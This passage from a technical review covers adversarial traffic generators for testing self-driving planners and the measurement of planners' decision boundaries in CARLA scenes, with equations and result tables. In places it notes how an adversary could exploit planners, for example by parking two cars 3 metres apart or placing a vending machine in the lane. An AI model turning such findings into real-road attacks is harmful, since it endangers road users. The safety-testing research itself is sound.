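| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Ego vehicle had a way out | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The traffic model made the attackers gentler and their crashes easier to avoid, but about one in nine still left the road.

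### STRIVE step by step

STRIVE's traffic model describes each vehicle's next 6 seconds with a short list of numbers, called latent variables. A prior estimates which values are likely from the past 2 seconds and the map. A decoder then turns the values into trajectories for all vehicles together, so that they react to one another. It outputs accelerations and passes them through a simple model of how cars move, which keeps the trajectories physically possible even when the values are unlikely. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes.

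The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a recorded scene, keeps the first 2 seconds, and finds latent values that reproduce the rest.
2. It decodes the values into traffic and runs the planner in it, as a black box.
3. It adjusts a separate set of latent values until the traffic model imitates the path that the planner has just driven.
4. It changes the other vehicles' latent values to bring one of them closer to the imitated ego vehicle, and returns to step 2.

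The third step lets STRIVE use gradients against a planner built from if-then rules, because the imitation of the planner is differentiable even when the planner isn't. Rempe and colleagues found that estimating gradients from repeated runs instead was about 40 times slower. STRIVE takes 6 to 7 minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

The collision objective that the fourth step minimises is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i,t}\delta_t^i\,\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert^2,\qquad \delta_t^i=\frac{e^{-\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j,s}e^{-\lVert y_s^j-\hat y_s\rVert}}$$

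where *y* is the position of vehicle *i* at time *t* and *ŷ* is the imitated ego vehicle's position. The weights δ add up to 1 and favour the vehicle and moment that come closest to a collision. Suppose only two vehicles and one moment mattered, with one vehicle 3 metres away and the other 8. The nearer one would get 99.3 per cent of the weight. The search therefore chooses its own attacker, whereas in AdvSim the tester's software picks one beforehand.

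The realism term penalises latent values that the prior considers unlikely:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\gamma^i\log p(z^i),\qquad \gamma^i=1-\sum_t\delta_t^i$$

Here *z* stands for a vehicle's latent values and *N* for the number of vehicles. In the example, γ is 0.993 for the distant vehicle but only 0.007 for the near one, so the term keeps the bystanders realistic but barely constrains the attacker. Rempe and colleagues designed it this way because the recordings contain no collisions, and a model restricted to likely behaviour rarely produces a crash. Further terms keep the scene close to the original recording and penalize the other vehicles for leaving the road or hitting each other.

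Once the planner has crashed, STRIVE runs a second optimisation to check whether the collision was avoidable. It keeps the other vehicles on their trajectories and changes the ego vehicle's latent values until the ego vehicle avoids the collision while still driving in a likely manner. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene. The test may count a collision as avoidable even when a planner on the road could not have avoided it, because the search uses the attacker's whole future trajectory, while the planner has to react as the attack unfolds.

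Rempe and colleagues attacked a rule-based planner of their own. It assumes that everyone follows the lanes, and picks the candidate trajectory that covers the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision. It crashed in 27.4 per cent of the attacked scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent of the same scenes before the attack. The second search found a way to avoid 86.8 per cent of those crashes, so the planner had an avoidable crash in about 24 per cent of the attacked scenes. The researchers had selected these scenes, fewer than 500 of an initial 1,200, because they looked likely to yield a useful collision, so they weren't typical.

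Head-on crashes were the most common kind, probably because this planner can't leave its lane. Its hand-written logic lacked the manoeuvre that would have avoided these crashes, a weakness unrelated to any threshold. Rempe and colleagues later used the scenes to retune the planner.

### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model can generate traffic by removing noise in steps, just as a diffusion planner generates a trajectory. Guidance turns this into an attack by adjusting the traffic slightly at each step to raise a score, such as the predicted chance that someone hits the ego vehicle.

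Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDiffuser*, keep the two jobs apart. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving supplies the realism. A small reward model supplies the hostility: it predicts future collisions with the ego vehicle, minus a penalty for collisions among the other cars. If the diffusion model's next step has mean μ and variance Σ, the guided step has mean

$$\mu+\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu)$$

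where *J* is the predicted reward. Only the reward model has to change when the attack moves to a new planner, and collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 steps of practice. AdvDiffuser also updates the traffic more than ten times a second, so it can respond while the planner drives. AdvSim and STRIVE run a fresh search for every scene and are far too slow for that.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods by using each to attack a simple rule-based planner. Adv-RL is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The third column measures how far the traffic's speeds, accelerations and times to collision differed from those in recorded traffic.

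| Traffic | Ego vehicle collides | Departure from recorded motion (hundredths) | Other vehicles collide with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, replayed | 8.5% | 0.14 | 0.0% |
| AdvSim | 18.5% | 3.48 | 0.9% |
| STRIVE | 10.3% | 2.64 | 0.4% |
| Adv-RL | 10.6% | 7.48 | 5.2% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.0% | 2.49 | 0.3% |

The more realistic attacks caused fewer collisions. AdvSim, which changes the attacker's actions directly, more than doubled the planner's collision rate. STRIVE and AdvDiffuser stayed closer to recorded driving but raised the rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Judging from the percentages, the test set appears to have had 426 scenes, in which case AdvDiffuser's lead over STRIVE amounts to three scenes. STRIVE also did much worse here than in its own study, perhaps because Xie and colleagues limited it to 20 rounds of search and attacked a different planner.

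### Fixing the conflict before the run

Later generators give the tester more control over the kind of attack. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025) sets only the attacker's destination, and a learned prediction model generates the path. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* specifies the attack as a temporal logic formula.

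An attack planned in advance can miss if the ego vehicle brakes, because a car on a fixed path may then cut in too far ahead to cause a collision. An attacker that replans freely may still cause a crash, but not necessarily through the planned cut-in. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by fixing the attacker, the manoeuvre and its timing before the run, and recalculating the exact path every half second.

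CrashDojo uses American crash records to choose a conflict. It lists what each nearby vehicle could do given the road layout, such as braking ahead of the ego vehicle, cutting in from the next lane or crossing its route. It then runs seven checks on each candidate, including whether crashes of that type make up at least 0.5 per cent of recorded crashes on similar roads and whether the vehicle could perform the manoeuvre. It selects the candidate that fails the fewest checks, breaking ties first by the least missing evidence and then by the strongest support in the crash records.

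In one nuScenes scene, for example, the chosen attacker has to move 2.8 metres sideways over 3.5 seconds, starting after 1.4 seconds, while it speeds up from 2.4 to 4.4 m/s. This schedule stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does. From the halfway point of the lane change, the guidance also pushes the attacker towards contact with the ego vehicle. This push is up to seven times stronger when the two cars appear likely to miss each other than when they are already converging.

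Jing and colleagues tested the value of manoeuvre-specific guidance by replacing it with a general push towards contact. The attacker's motion then deviated 14 per cent more from recorded driving when the ego vehicle ran IDM, and 12 per cent more when it ran Diffusion Planner. The range of conflicts was narrow, however. Of the 200 requests in the main test, which covered five planners, 164 involved only a change in the attacker's speed in its lane or along its route, and none involved a merge.

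### Optimising against a particular planner

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* deals with a weakness of guidance. Each nudge is small, but together they can carry the traffic far from anything in the recordings. The method, called Nexus-Ω when it runs on a traffic generator named Nexus, therefore limits every nudge. At each denoising step, the generator predicts a finished scene *x̃*, and Nexus-Ω replaces it with

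$$\hat x=\arg\max_x\;\big[\lambda R(x)-\mathrm{KL}(x,\tilde x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(x,\tilde x)\le\kappa$$

*R* rewards smooth, physically possible driving without collisions, and λ sets its weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the change would alter the generator's next step. Here it is proportional to the squared distance between the two scenes, divided by the remaining noise variance. The limit κ therefore allows large changes early, when the scene is still mostly noise, and only small corrections near the end.

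To illustrate the effect, the researchers trained a diffusion model on five separate clusters of points in a plane and rewarded it for producing points near a target outside the clusters. With the limit, the points moved towards the target but the clusters remained, whereas without it many points ended up in the empty space between them. In traffic scenes, removing the limit cut the share that passed basic checks from 72 to 18 per cent.

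Nexus-Ω generates an attack by setting up a game inside its generator between two simulated drivers, who take turns revising their trajectories. The ego driver tries to drive smoothly and avoid a collision. The attacker also tries to drive smoothly, while making the ego driver's result as bad as possible. When the ego driver has to act to avoid a collision, the method calculates which direction the attacker should move to reduce the remaining room. To target a particular planner, the method takes that planner's intended trajectory as input, so that the simulated ego driver behaves much like the planner.

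The attack raised the share of scenes with a time to collision below one second from 6.5 to 18.6 per cent for IDM, and from 14.8 to 23.2 per cent for an ego vehicle that kept its speed and direction. The third target replayed a recording, so none of the three was a learned planner. Generating an 8-second scene takes about 5 seconds, and the researchers leave using the method in closed-loop simulators to future work.

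### Whether failures transfer

An adversary who can't run the target planner has to prepare the attack on a substitute. This works only if the substitute's failures come from difficulties that planners share, and researchers disagree about how far this is true.

Wang and colleagues used AdvSim to build scenes against each of four systems, then ran all four in every set of scenes. IL is a plain imitation planner. NMP and P3 are end-to-end planners that learn to estimate where it is safe to drive. PLT learns how to weigh safety costs that engineers designed. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision within 5 seconds, in open loop.

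| Scenes built against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

Among NMP, PLT and P3, an attack raised the collision rate of the system it was built against by about 24 percentage points on average, but raised the rates of the other two by only 6.5. PLT and P3 collided less often in scenes built against IL than in the original traffic. Scenes built against P3, which had the fewest collisions to begin with, transferred best. A system that drives well may therefore be a better substitute for the target, though four systems are too few to be sure.

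None of the four is purely rule-based. In the AdvDiffuser study, Xie and colleagues included a rule-based planner along with SimNet and TrafficSim, two learned traffic models that drove the ego vehicle. They built attacks against one planner and tested them on another.

| Attack built on | Tested on | AdvSim | STRIVE | Adv-RL | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 18.5% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
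| SimNet | Rule-based | 16.2% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| TrafficSim | Rule-based | 16.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Rule-based | SimNet | 20.9% | 18.5% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| TrafficSim | SimNet | 33.3% | 19.5% | 27.9% | 17.4% |
| Rule-based | TrafficSim | 20.9% | 16.4% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| SimNet | TrafficSim | 31.7% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 15.5% |

The rule-based planner had the lowest collision rates under every method. Xie and colleagues argue that attacks work better when the attacker can predict the target, and that a neural attacker predicts another neural network more accurately than a set of rules. But SimNet and TrafficSim may simply drive worse in general, since they were designed to simulate traffic and the study doesn't report their collision rates in replayed recordings. The table therefore doesn't establish that learned planners are easier to exploit.

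Testers often develop attacks on a rule-based planner as a stand-in for the planner they want to test, because it is simple and easy to interpret. AdvSim attacks developed this way made the learned planner SimNet crash in 20.9 per cent of scenes, compared with 33.3 per cent for those developed on TrafficSim. The choice of stand-in made a difference of only about a point for STRIVE, and AdvDiffuser caused slightly more collisions with the rule-based one. A likely reason is that AdvSim's search adapts closely to the planner it is developed on, while the other two methods depend more on general traffic behaviour. A rule-based stand-in is therefore a poor choice for finding the particular weaknesses of a learned planner. It is also a poor filter for scenes, because a learned planner may still crash in one that the rule-based planner handles safely.

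Attacks lost little effectiveness in the opposite direction. AdvSim's collision rate against the rule-based planner fell by 13 per cent when the attack came from SimNet. Since 8.5 of the original 18.5 percentage points also occurred in replayed traffic, the attack lost 23 per cent of the collisions it had added.

CrashDojo also uses IDM as a stand-in when choosing attack strength. Jing and colleagues tried several strengths on IDM in 12 scenes per dataset, kept the one that produced the most valid contacts, and used it against all five planners. The chosen strength was 16 times higher on nuPlan than on nuScenes, so it depends on the setting and may not be the best one for a learned planner.

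Learned planners seem to share some weaknesses. *Challenger* (2025) collected scenes in which one of four end-to-end planners crashed and found that a substantial portion also made the others crash. Some of those scenes may be hard for any planner. The study also counted a failure if a planner crashed in at least one of its runs, which makes transfer look more common than a single run would. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack policy worked on a second planner without retraining and kept an attribution rate of 86 per cent, which measures how often the planner bore responsibility, not how often it crashed.

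By contrast, Seyam and colleagues found different weaknesses in two end-to-end planners. Their attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on threats, while those on SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on threats and sudden braking. Each planner also improved more after training on scenes built against it than on scenes built against the other. The two findings are compatible because a substitute planner exposes the failures that many planners share, but finding the rest requires access to the target.

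### Plausible and likely

Claims that these attacks are realistic depend on how researchers measure realism. The simplest measures count violations, such as leaving the road, hitting other traffic or exceeding physical limits. Recorded driving also fails these checks, so beyond a certain point a better score no longer means more realistic traffic. By the Nexus-Ω study's criteria, only 71.7 per cent of recorded nuPlan scenes were valid, slightly fewer than the 72.3 per cent of scenes that Nexus-Ω generated without an attack. Nearly 14 per cent of the recorded scenes were counted as containing a collision, presumably because of small errors in the recorded positions and sizes. In AdvDiffuser's study, vehicles in generated traffic left the road less often than those in the recordings, where cars parked at the roadside counted as off the road.

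Other measures compare the distribution of speeds or accelerations with that in recordings. If they cover all vehicles, as CrashDojo's main ones do, they can hide the attacker's behaviour. With one attacker among 20 vehicles, 95 per cent of the data comes from cars behaving normally. Jing and colleagues also measured the attacker alone. When the ego vehicle ran IDM, the attacker's discrepancy from recorded motion was 0.78, compared with 0.84 when the traffic model drove the same car without any attack. The car thus scored as closer to recorded driving when it was attacking, which is implausible. The measure compares how often each level of acceleration and jerk occurs, and ignores where the car was and what it was doing to others at the time.

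A traffic model can also score how likely a trajectory is. By this measure, Rempe and colleagues found the trajectories of STRIVE's attackers far more likely than those generated without a traffic model. However, they scored them with the same model that had guided STRIVE's search, so the result was close to guaranteed. Their comparison with the nearest recorded trajectory is better evidence of realism, because the search didn't optimise for that measure.

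Even a perfect score on all these measures would show only that the attacker's trajectory is plausible, meaning that a human driver might drive it. It would not show that the trajectory is likely to occur at the moment when it hurts the ego vehicle. Suppose a driver brakes hard once per hour of driving. Hard braking is then ordinary, but the chance that it falls within one particular half-second is 1 in 7,200. The chance that two such drivers independently brake hard in that same half-second is about 1 in 52 million, even though each trajectory would look normal on its own.

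Xie and colleagues question how much very unlikely dangerous scenarios help make driving systems safer, and suggest estimating how likely a simulated scene is to occur on real roads. That estimate would help a company predict how often its cars will crash. It matters much less for exploitability, because an adversary chooses when to act. The adversary is limited by whether a person could carry out the manoeuvre with the necessary timing, which none of these realism measures tests.

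Keeping scenarios close to recorded traffic also limits which failures a search can find. STRIVE, AdvDiffuser and CrashDojo all steer vehicles towards a collision. None places boxes beside a lane or rewards causing an unnecessary stop, so all three could miss the problem with a side buffer like Apollo's.

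## Measuring where a planner's decision flips

The argument about thresholds depends on rule-based planners changing their decisions more abruptly than learned ones. Searches for failures don't test this, because they record where a planner fails but not how its behaviour changes as the scene approaches that point. To compare two planners, a tester has to change a scene in small steps and record each planner's decision at every step.

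### Location, sharpness and correctness

Suppose a tester gradually narrows the gap between two parked cars and runs the planner several times at each width. At some point the ego vehicle stops driving through. The location of this decision boundary is the width at which the vehicle drives through in half the runs. Its sharpness is how quickly that share changes with width near the boundary. Its correctness is how close the location is to the narrowest gap the vehicle can fit through.

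A logistic curve describes location and sharpness:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x^*)}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of driving on at width *x*, *x*\* is the location of the flip and β is its sharpness. The probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the width increases by about 4.4/β. With β = 10 per metre (an invented value), that is 44 centimetres, and with β = 100 per metre it is 4.4 centimetres. The formula doesn't measure whether the planner's decision is correct, which depends on a separate judgement about which widths are passable.

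As with Apollo's side buffer, an adversary benefits mainly when the planner's threshold is in the wrong place. If a planner stops at every gap narrower than 3 metres but the car needs only 2.3, it hardly matters whether the planner switches from driving to stopping over one centimetre of gap width or twenty.

How sharply the decision flips is also a poor test of whether a planner contains hand-written thresholds. In any single run the car either goes or stops, so a deterministic planner, even a neural network, flips abruptly in a deterministic simulator. A gradual curve appears only if something varies between runs, such as the traffic, the sensor readings or random numbers inside the planner. A hand-written threshold can therefore produce a gradual curve if the measurements are noisy.

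### Earlier ways of mapping the boundary

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles using Gaussian Process Classification*, simulated a radar-equipped car approaching the back of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the angle the radar covered, and recorded whether the vehicles collided. They then used a Gaussian process classifier to estimate the probability of a collision for untried combinations, on the assumption that similar combinations have similar outcomes. The estimated boundary between collision and no collision lies where this probability is one half.

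In one example, the car collided at 47.3 km/h when the vehicle ahead was doing 15.8 km/h and the radar covered 11.4 degrees. It avoided a collision at nearly the same speeds when the radar covered 13.3 degrees. The classifier put a boundary point at about 12.3 degrees. Its estimates were fuzzy in some places because too few simulations had been run there, not because the car's behaviour changed gradually.

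Researchers still use Gaussian processes in this way, often to choose the next test as well. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) mapped the weather in which object detectors meet a fixed standard, using about 69 tests on average instead of the 729 in a full grid. They also distinguish how far a detector scores above the standard from how close it is to failing, a distinction that applies to planners too. A detector that scores only slightly above the standard can still be far from failing if its score changes slowly as the weather gets worse.

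Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched instead for pairs of nearly identical starting states where the planner keeps the car in its lane from only one of the two. The states could differ by at most 40 centimetres in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in direction. In one pair, the car stayed in its lane at about 24 km/h and left it at about 27 km/h. Because chance can decide which of two such close states fails, the researchers ran each pair three more times and kept it only if the result held at least twice.

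They applied the search to a camera-based neural network at four stages of training and to a hand-written controller. It found an average of 4.8 to 10.7 pairs for the network and 1.3 for the controller. These counts depend on how often the search reaches a boundary at all, so they don't measure sharpness. They suggest the hand-written controller was harder to push into failure, but it knew the car's exact position. The task was also to follow an empty track, so neither planner had to decide whether a gap was wide enough.

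### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond Infraction Scores*. They tested a rule-based planner and six learned ones in seven families of CARLA scenes. Each family varies one measured factor, such as corridor width, and keeps the rest of the scene the same. Every planner drove each scene under three traffic seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random traffic.

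The researchers then estimated two curves for each planner. The commitment curve gives the probability that the car attempts the passage, and the competence curve gives the probability that it gets through without touching anything. Where commitment is higher than competence, the car keeps entering gaps it can't get through cleanly.

Bulat and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each set of results and reported the width at which it crosses one half. This works only if the car sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same width. If it always stopped at one width and always drove at the next, any steep enough curve between the two fits equally well. In that case, they reported the midpoint, with the two widths as a bracket.

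They judged correctness by measuring the scenes directly. A corridor counts as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide. The car's body takes up 1.84 metres and the mirrors add 13 centimetres on each side, which leaves 10 centimetres of clearance per side. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the benchmark on which this work builds, instead used a rule-based planner to check that a scene was solvable. That check goes wrong if the planner has a weakness of its own.

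Bulat and colleagues summarise the decisions in a measure called decision accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{clean passes}}{\text{runs in passable scenes}}+\frac{\text{stops}}{\text{runs in blocked scenes}}\right)$$

Suppose a planner passes cleanly in 15 of 24 runs through passable corridors and stops in 9 of 12 runs at blocked ones. Its decision accuracy is (0.625 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.69. A planner that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that always goes, unless it hits something in a passable corridor, which lowers its score.

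### Between two parked cars

The rule-based planner in these tests is PDM-Lite, a different program from PDM-Closed that also uses IDM. Bulat and colleagues call it the expert because other researchers train learned planners on its driving. The simulator gives it the true positions of objects, and it avoids obstacles by shifting its route sideways in a scripted way. According to *DriveLM* (2023), it takes a target speed from IDM and simulates the next 2 seconds at that speed. IDM's formula is smooth, but the planner adds a yes-or-no check, setting the target speed to zero if the simulated car overlaps another object (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024).

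In the main test, the ego vehicle had to pass between two parked cars. The researchers used twelve widths, from 3.64 metres down to a closed road. Eight were passable and four were blocked, so each planner had 24 passable runs and 12 blocked ones. The last column of the table shows how far each planner's competence boundary lies above 2.30 metres, the minimum passable width.

| Planner | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from | Stops in blocked runs | Excess over 2.30 m |
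|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (rule-based) | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 | 0.84 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 | 0.54 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 | 0.49 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 | 0.21 m |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 | 0.60 m |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 | 1.08 m |

The rule-based expert stopped at a gap of 3.02 metres and drove through at 3.26 metres under all three seeds. At the midpoint of 3.14 metres, the car would have 65 centimetres to spare on each side, more than Apollo's side buffer requires. An adversary could therefore stop the expert by parking two cars 3 metres apart. The published averages imply that the expert stopped in 12 of the 24 runs where the gap was passable. TFv6, a learned planner that uses a camera, lidar and radar, has the same weakness over a smaller range of widths, and stopped in 8 of its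 24 passable runs.

BridgeDrive and SimLingo have the opposite problem. Narrowing the gap never made them stop, even when the two parked cars closed the road completely. They drove into the cars instead, and BridgeDrive pushed one car up to 55 metres.

### Which boundary is sharper

The expert's results switch cleanly from stopping to driving, whereas TFv6 gave mixed results near its boundary. The rule-based boundary may therefore be sharper, but three runs per width are too few to establish this. A planner with a 20 per cent chance of driving on at a given width will still stop in all three runs about half the time. At 95 per cent confidence, three stops in three runs rule out only a chance of driving on above 63 per cent.

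The steps are also coarse. The expert flips somewhere between 3.02 and 3.26 metres, and the test can't distinguish a jump at a single point from a change spread over most of those 24 centimetres. For TFv6, the researchers give a 95 per cent interval of 2.59 to 3.06 metres, which describes the uncertainty about where the boundary lies, not the distance over which TFv6's behaviour changes. A few rounds of bisection, with many runs at each width, would give a much better comparison.

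Even a well-measured difference might come from the planners' inputs. The expert receives exact positions, while TFv6 has to estimate them from sensor data, which could easily blur its boundary. PlanT 2.0 would be a fairer comparison because it is a learned planner that also receives exact positions. But one of its three trained versions stopped in only 3 of the 12 blocked runs and the other two never stopped, so there was hardly a boundary to measure.

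The simulator also adds noise. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics diverged. The planner had already decided to go by then, so the noise in this scene would affect what happens after contact more than the decision itself.

An earlier study, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), gives better evidence of sharp boundaries in a learned planner. The researchers changed one input at a time and recorded the planner's output. In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the ego vehicle's lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to go around. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle step by step, as if it had already begun to pull out. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's target speed jumped to that of normal driving, although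 the oncoming traffic was still there.

This threshold comes from the training data. PlanT 2.0 learned from PDM-Lite, whose hand-written rules let it start to pull out only when the road is free. In PDM-Lite's demonstrations, a car that has turned towards the other lane always has a clear road, so PlanT 2.0 learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go.

The same study found another switch in a scene where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 correctly slowed down more as the distance shrank. But below 6 metres, it predicted driving at 36 km/h, straight into the other car. The researchers explain that the planner had never encountered such a late cut-in during training.

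Both tests changed only the planner's input, so they don't show how often these situations would arise in closed loop. But they show that a learned planner can change its decision as abruptly as a rule-based one, and that varying one number is enough to find the point where it does. So there is no good evidence that rule-based planners generally have sharper decision boundaries.

### Different objects, different boundaries

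A learned planner's boundary can also move when the measured gap stays the same. Neither TFv6 nor SimLingo seems to apply a fixed minimum width. TFv6 refused most gaps between parked cars below about 2.8 metres. In scenarios with a gap between a vending machine and street barriers, it attempted every gap down to 2.32 metres, but it passed cleanly only at 2.69 metres or wider and scraped the barriers in narrower gaps. SimLingo needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars, more than any other planner, but only 2.44 metres beside the barriers, less than any other.

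The expert's behavior also depends on the type of object, because its scripted avoidance doesn't treat street barriers as obstacles. Bulat and colleagues therefore left the expert out of the street-barrier family.

TFv6 behaved most strangely when a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the edge of an otherwise open road. It did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing reached into its lane. It passed in every run only when the objects reached furthest into the lane, by 1.09 metres. The researchers suggest that it reacts to the cluttered scene rather than the size of the obstruction. TFv6 stopped unnecessarily for harmless roadside objects, so a learned planner can have much the same weakness as Apollo showed with its two boxes. The expert, TF++ and SimLingo passed cleanly every time.

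To test the effect of the object alone, Bulat and colleagues placed fourteen objects half a metre into the lane, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TFv6 failed to pass the vending machine and a plastic chair under two of three seeds each, and passed the other twelve objects every time. Four failures in 42 runs are weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

Fail2Drive contains a much larger effect of this kind. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left the big warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The planner had the sign's exact position, so the failure wasn't a perception error. Its reaction depended on the cones, which a sweep that varied only the distance to the construction site would have missed.

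### The vending machine that the expert always hits

In one family, a vending machine reached between 49 and 68 centimetres into the lane and left at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs. It never stopped, so its commitment curve is flat and has no decision boundary. The machine alone can't explain the collisions, because the expert passed it cleanly at a similar depth when 8 metres of road were free. Bulat and colleagues don't identify the cause.

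This failure doesn't fit the usual division, in which rule-based planners stop too often and learned ones crash. An adversary could cause a collision by putting the machine anywhere in the tested range. The failure also shows why a planner shouldn't decide which scenes count as solvable. Fail2Drive's method would have marked all of these passable scenes as blocked because the expert collided in them.

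The learned planners weren't safer as a group. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from the expert's demonstrations, also each hit the machine in all 36 runs, as did SimLingo. PlanT 2.0 passed cleanly in only 6 of 108 runs across its three versions, and HiP-AD in 20 of 36. TF++ passed 8 times, refused 25 times and touched the machine 3 times, so an adversary could usually have stopped it but rarely have made it crash.

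### Gaps in oncoming traffic

The last two families test a left turn across a lane of oncoming cars. One varies the cars' speed and the other their spacing. Whether a gap is long enough depends on how the traffic actually moves, so the researchers measured the gaps from the recordings. The ego vehicle needs about 2 seconds to cross from a standstill and about 1 second if it is already rolling, and the researchers added half a second to each as a safety margin. A gap too short even for a rolling crossing counts as one where the planner should wait, and a gap long enough to cross from a standstill counts as usable. Decision accuracy excludes the gaps in between.

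Each planner faced 29 gaps that were too short. The expert waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3, and the other learned planners at none. The planners that never waited included TF++ and HiP-AD, which had stopped at nearly every blocked corridor. The ability to stop for a stationary obstacle evidently doesn't carry over to a moving one.

All planners went at every usable gap. The expert crossed cleanly every time, but most of the learned planners sometimes failed to. When the researchers varied the traffic's speed, the expert's commitment and competence boundaries lay close together, at 1.93 and 2.08 seconds. TFv6 collided in long gaps as well as short ones. Its competence boundary is nominally 2.87 seconds, but the interval runs from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, more because the gap's length has little to do with whether TFv6 succeeds than because the boundary is gradual.

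Always starting from rest helped the expert here, but it also meant that the expert never used the gaps that a car can cross only if it is already moving. PlanT 2.0 and HiP-AD took all of those gaps. The expert's hand-written logic is still far from correct by the researchers' rule, since it went at 16 of the 29 gaps where the rule called for waiting.

### What the scores reward

The expert had the highest decision accuracy, followed by TFv6. The driving score is CARLA's standard measure. Both columns are averages over the parked cars and the two traffic families.

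| Planner | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, best version | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 72.6 |
| TF++ | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 59.5 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 71.8 |

The expert's lead comes mostly from the traffic gaps. For the parked cars, the expert refused half of the passable corridors and stopped at all the blocked ones, which gives it 0.75 by the formula, while TFv6 could reach up to 0.83. The vending machine family doesn't count towards these averages because it contains no blocked scenes, so a planner that hit the machine in every run can still come first.

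The ranking also depends on the 2.30-metre limit and the half-second margin. Bulat and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 1 second, and separately counted a 2.07-metre corridor as passable. The expert stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, but the planners in the middle changed places.

BridgeDrive has the lowest decision accuracy but one of the higher driving scores. This can happen under the scoring formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. A car that correctly stops in front of a blockage 40 per cent of the way along its route scores 40. A car that forces its way past, hits one parked car and reaches the end scores 60. If it hits two parked cars, it scores 36.

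The actual scores show the same pattern. In the blocked corridors, SimLingo made contact every time and averaged 52.2, while the three planners that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also made contact every time but averaged only 36.1, so colliding doesn't always score higher than stopping. In the vending machine scenario, the expert hit the machine in every run and scored 63.5, while TF++ didn't try to pass in most runs and scored 50.8.

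On long routes, the same formula can reward stopping early. According to CARLA's leaderboard page, participants found they could score higher by ending a route partway, because each further offence multiplied the score by a factor below one. In March 2025, version 2.1 of the leaderboard replaced this multiplication with a linear penalty.

Decision accuracy can also hide a change, as Bulat and colleagues found when they applied the method to a learned planner for a warehouse robot. In one family of scenarios, stacks of cartons narrowed the aisle. The original planner passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs with passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs with blocked ones, for a decision accuracy of (0.31 + 1)/2, or 0.66. After further training on other scenes, it passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked runs, which lowered its decision accuracy to 0.50. Averaged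 over all three warehouse families, however, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, although it no longer stopped at any blocked gap.

### From a sweep to an attack

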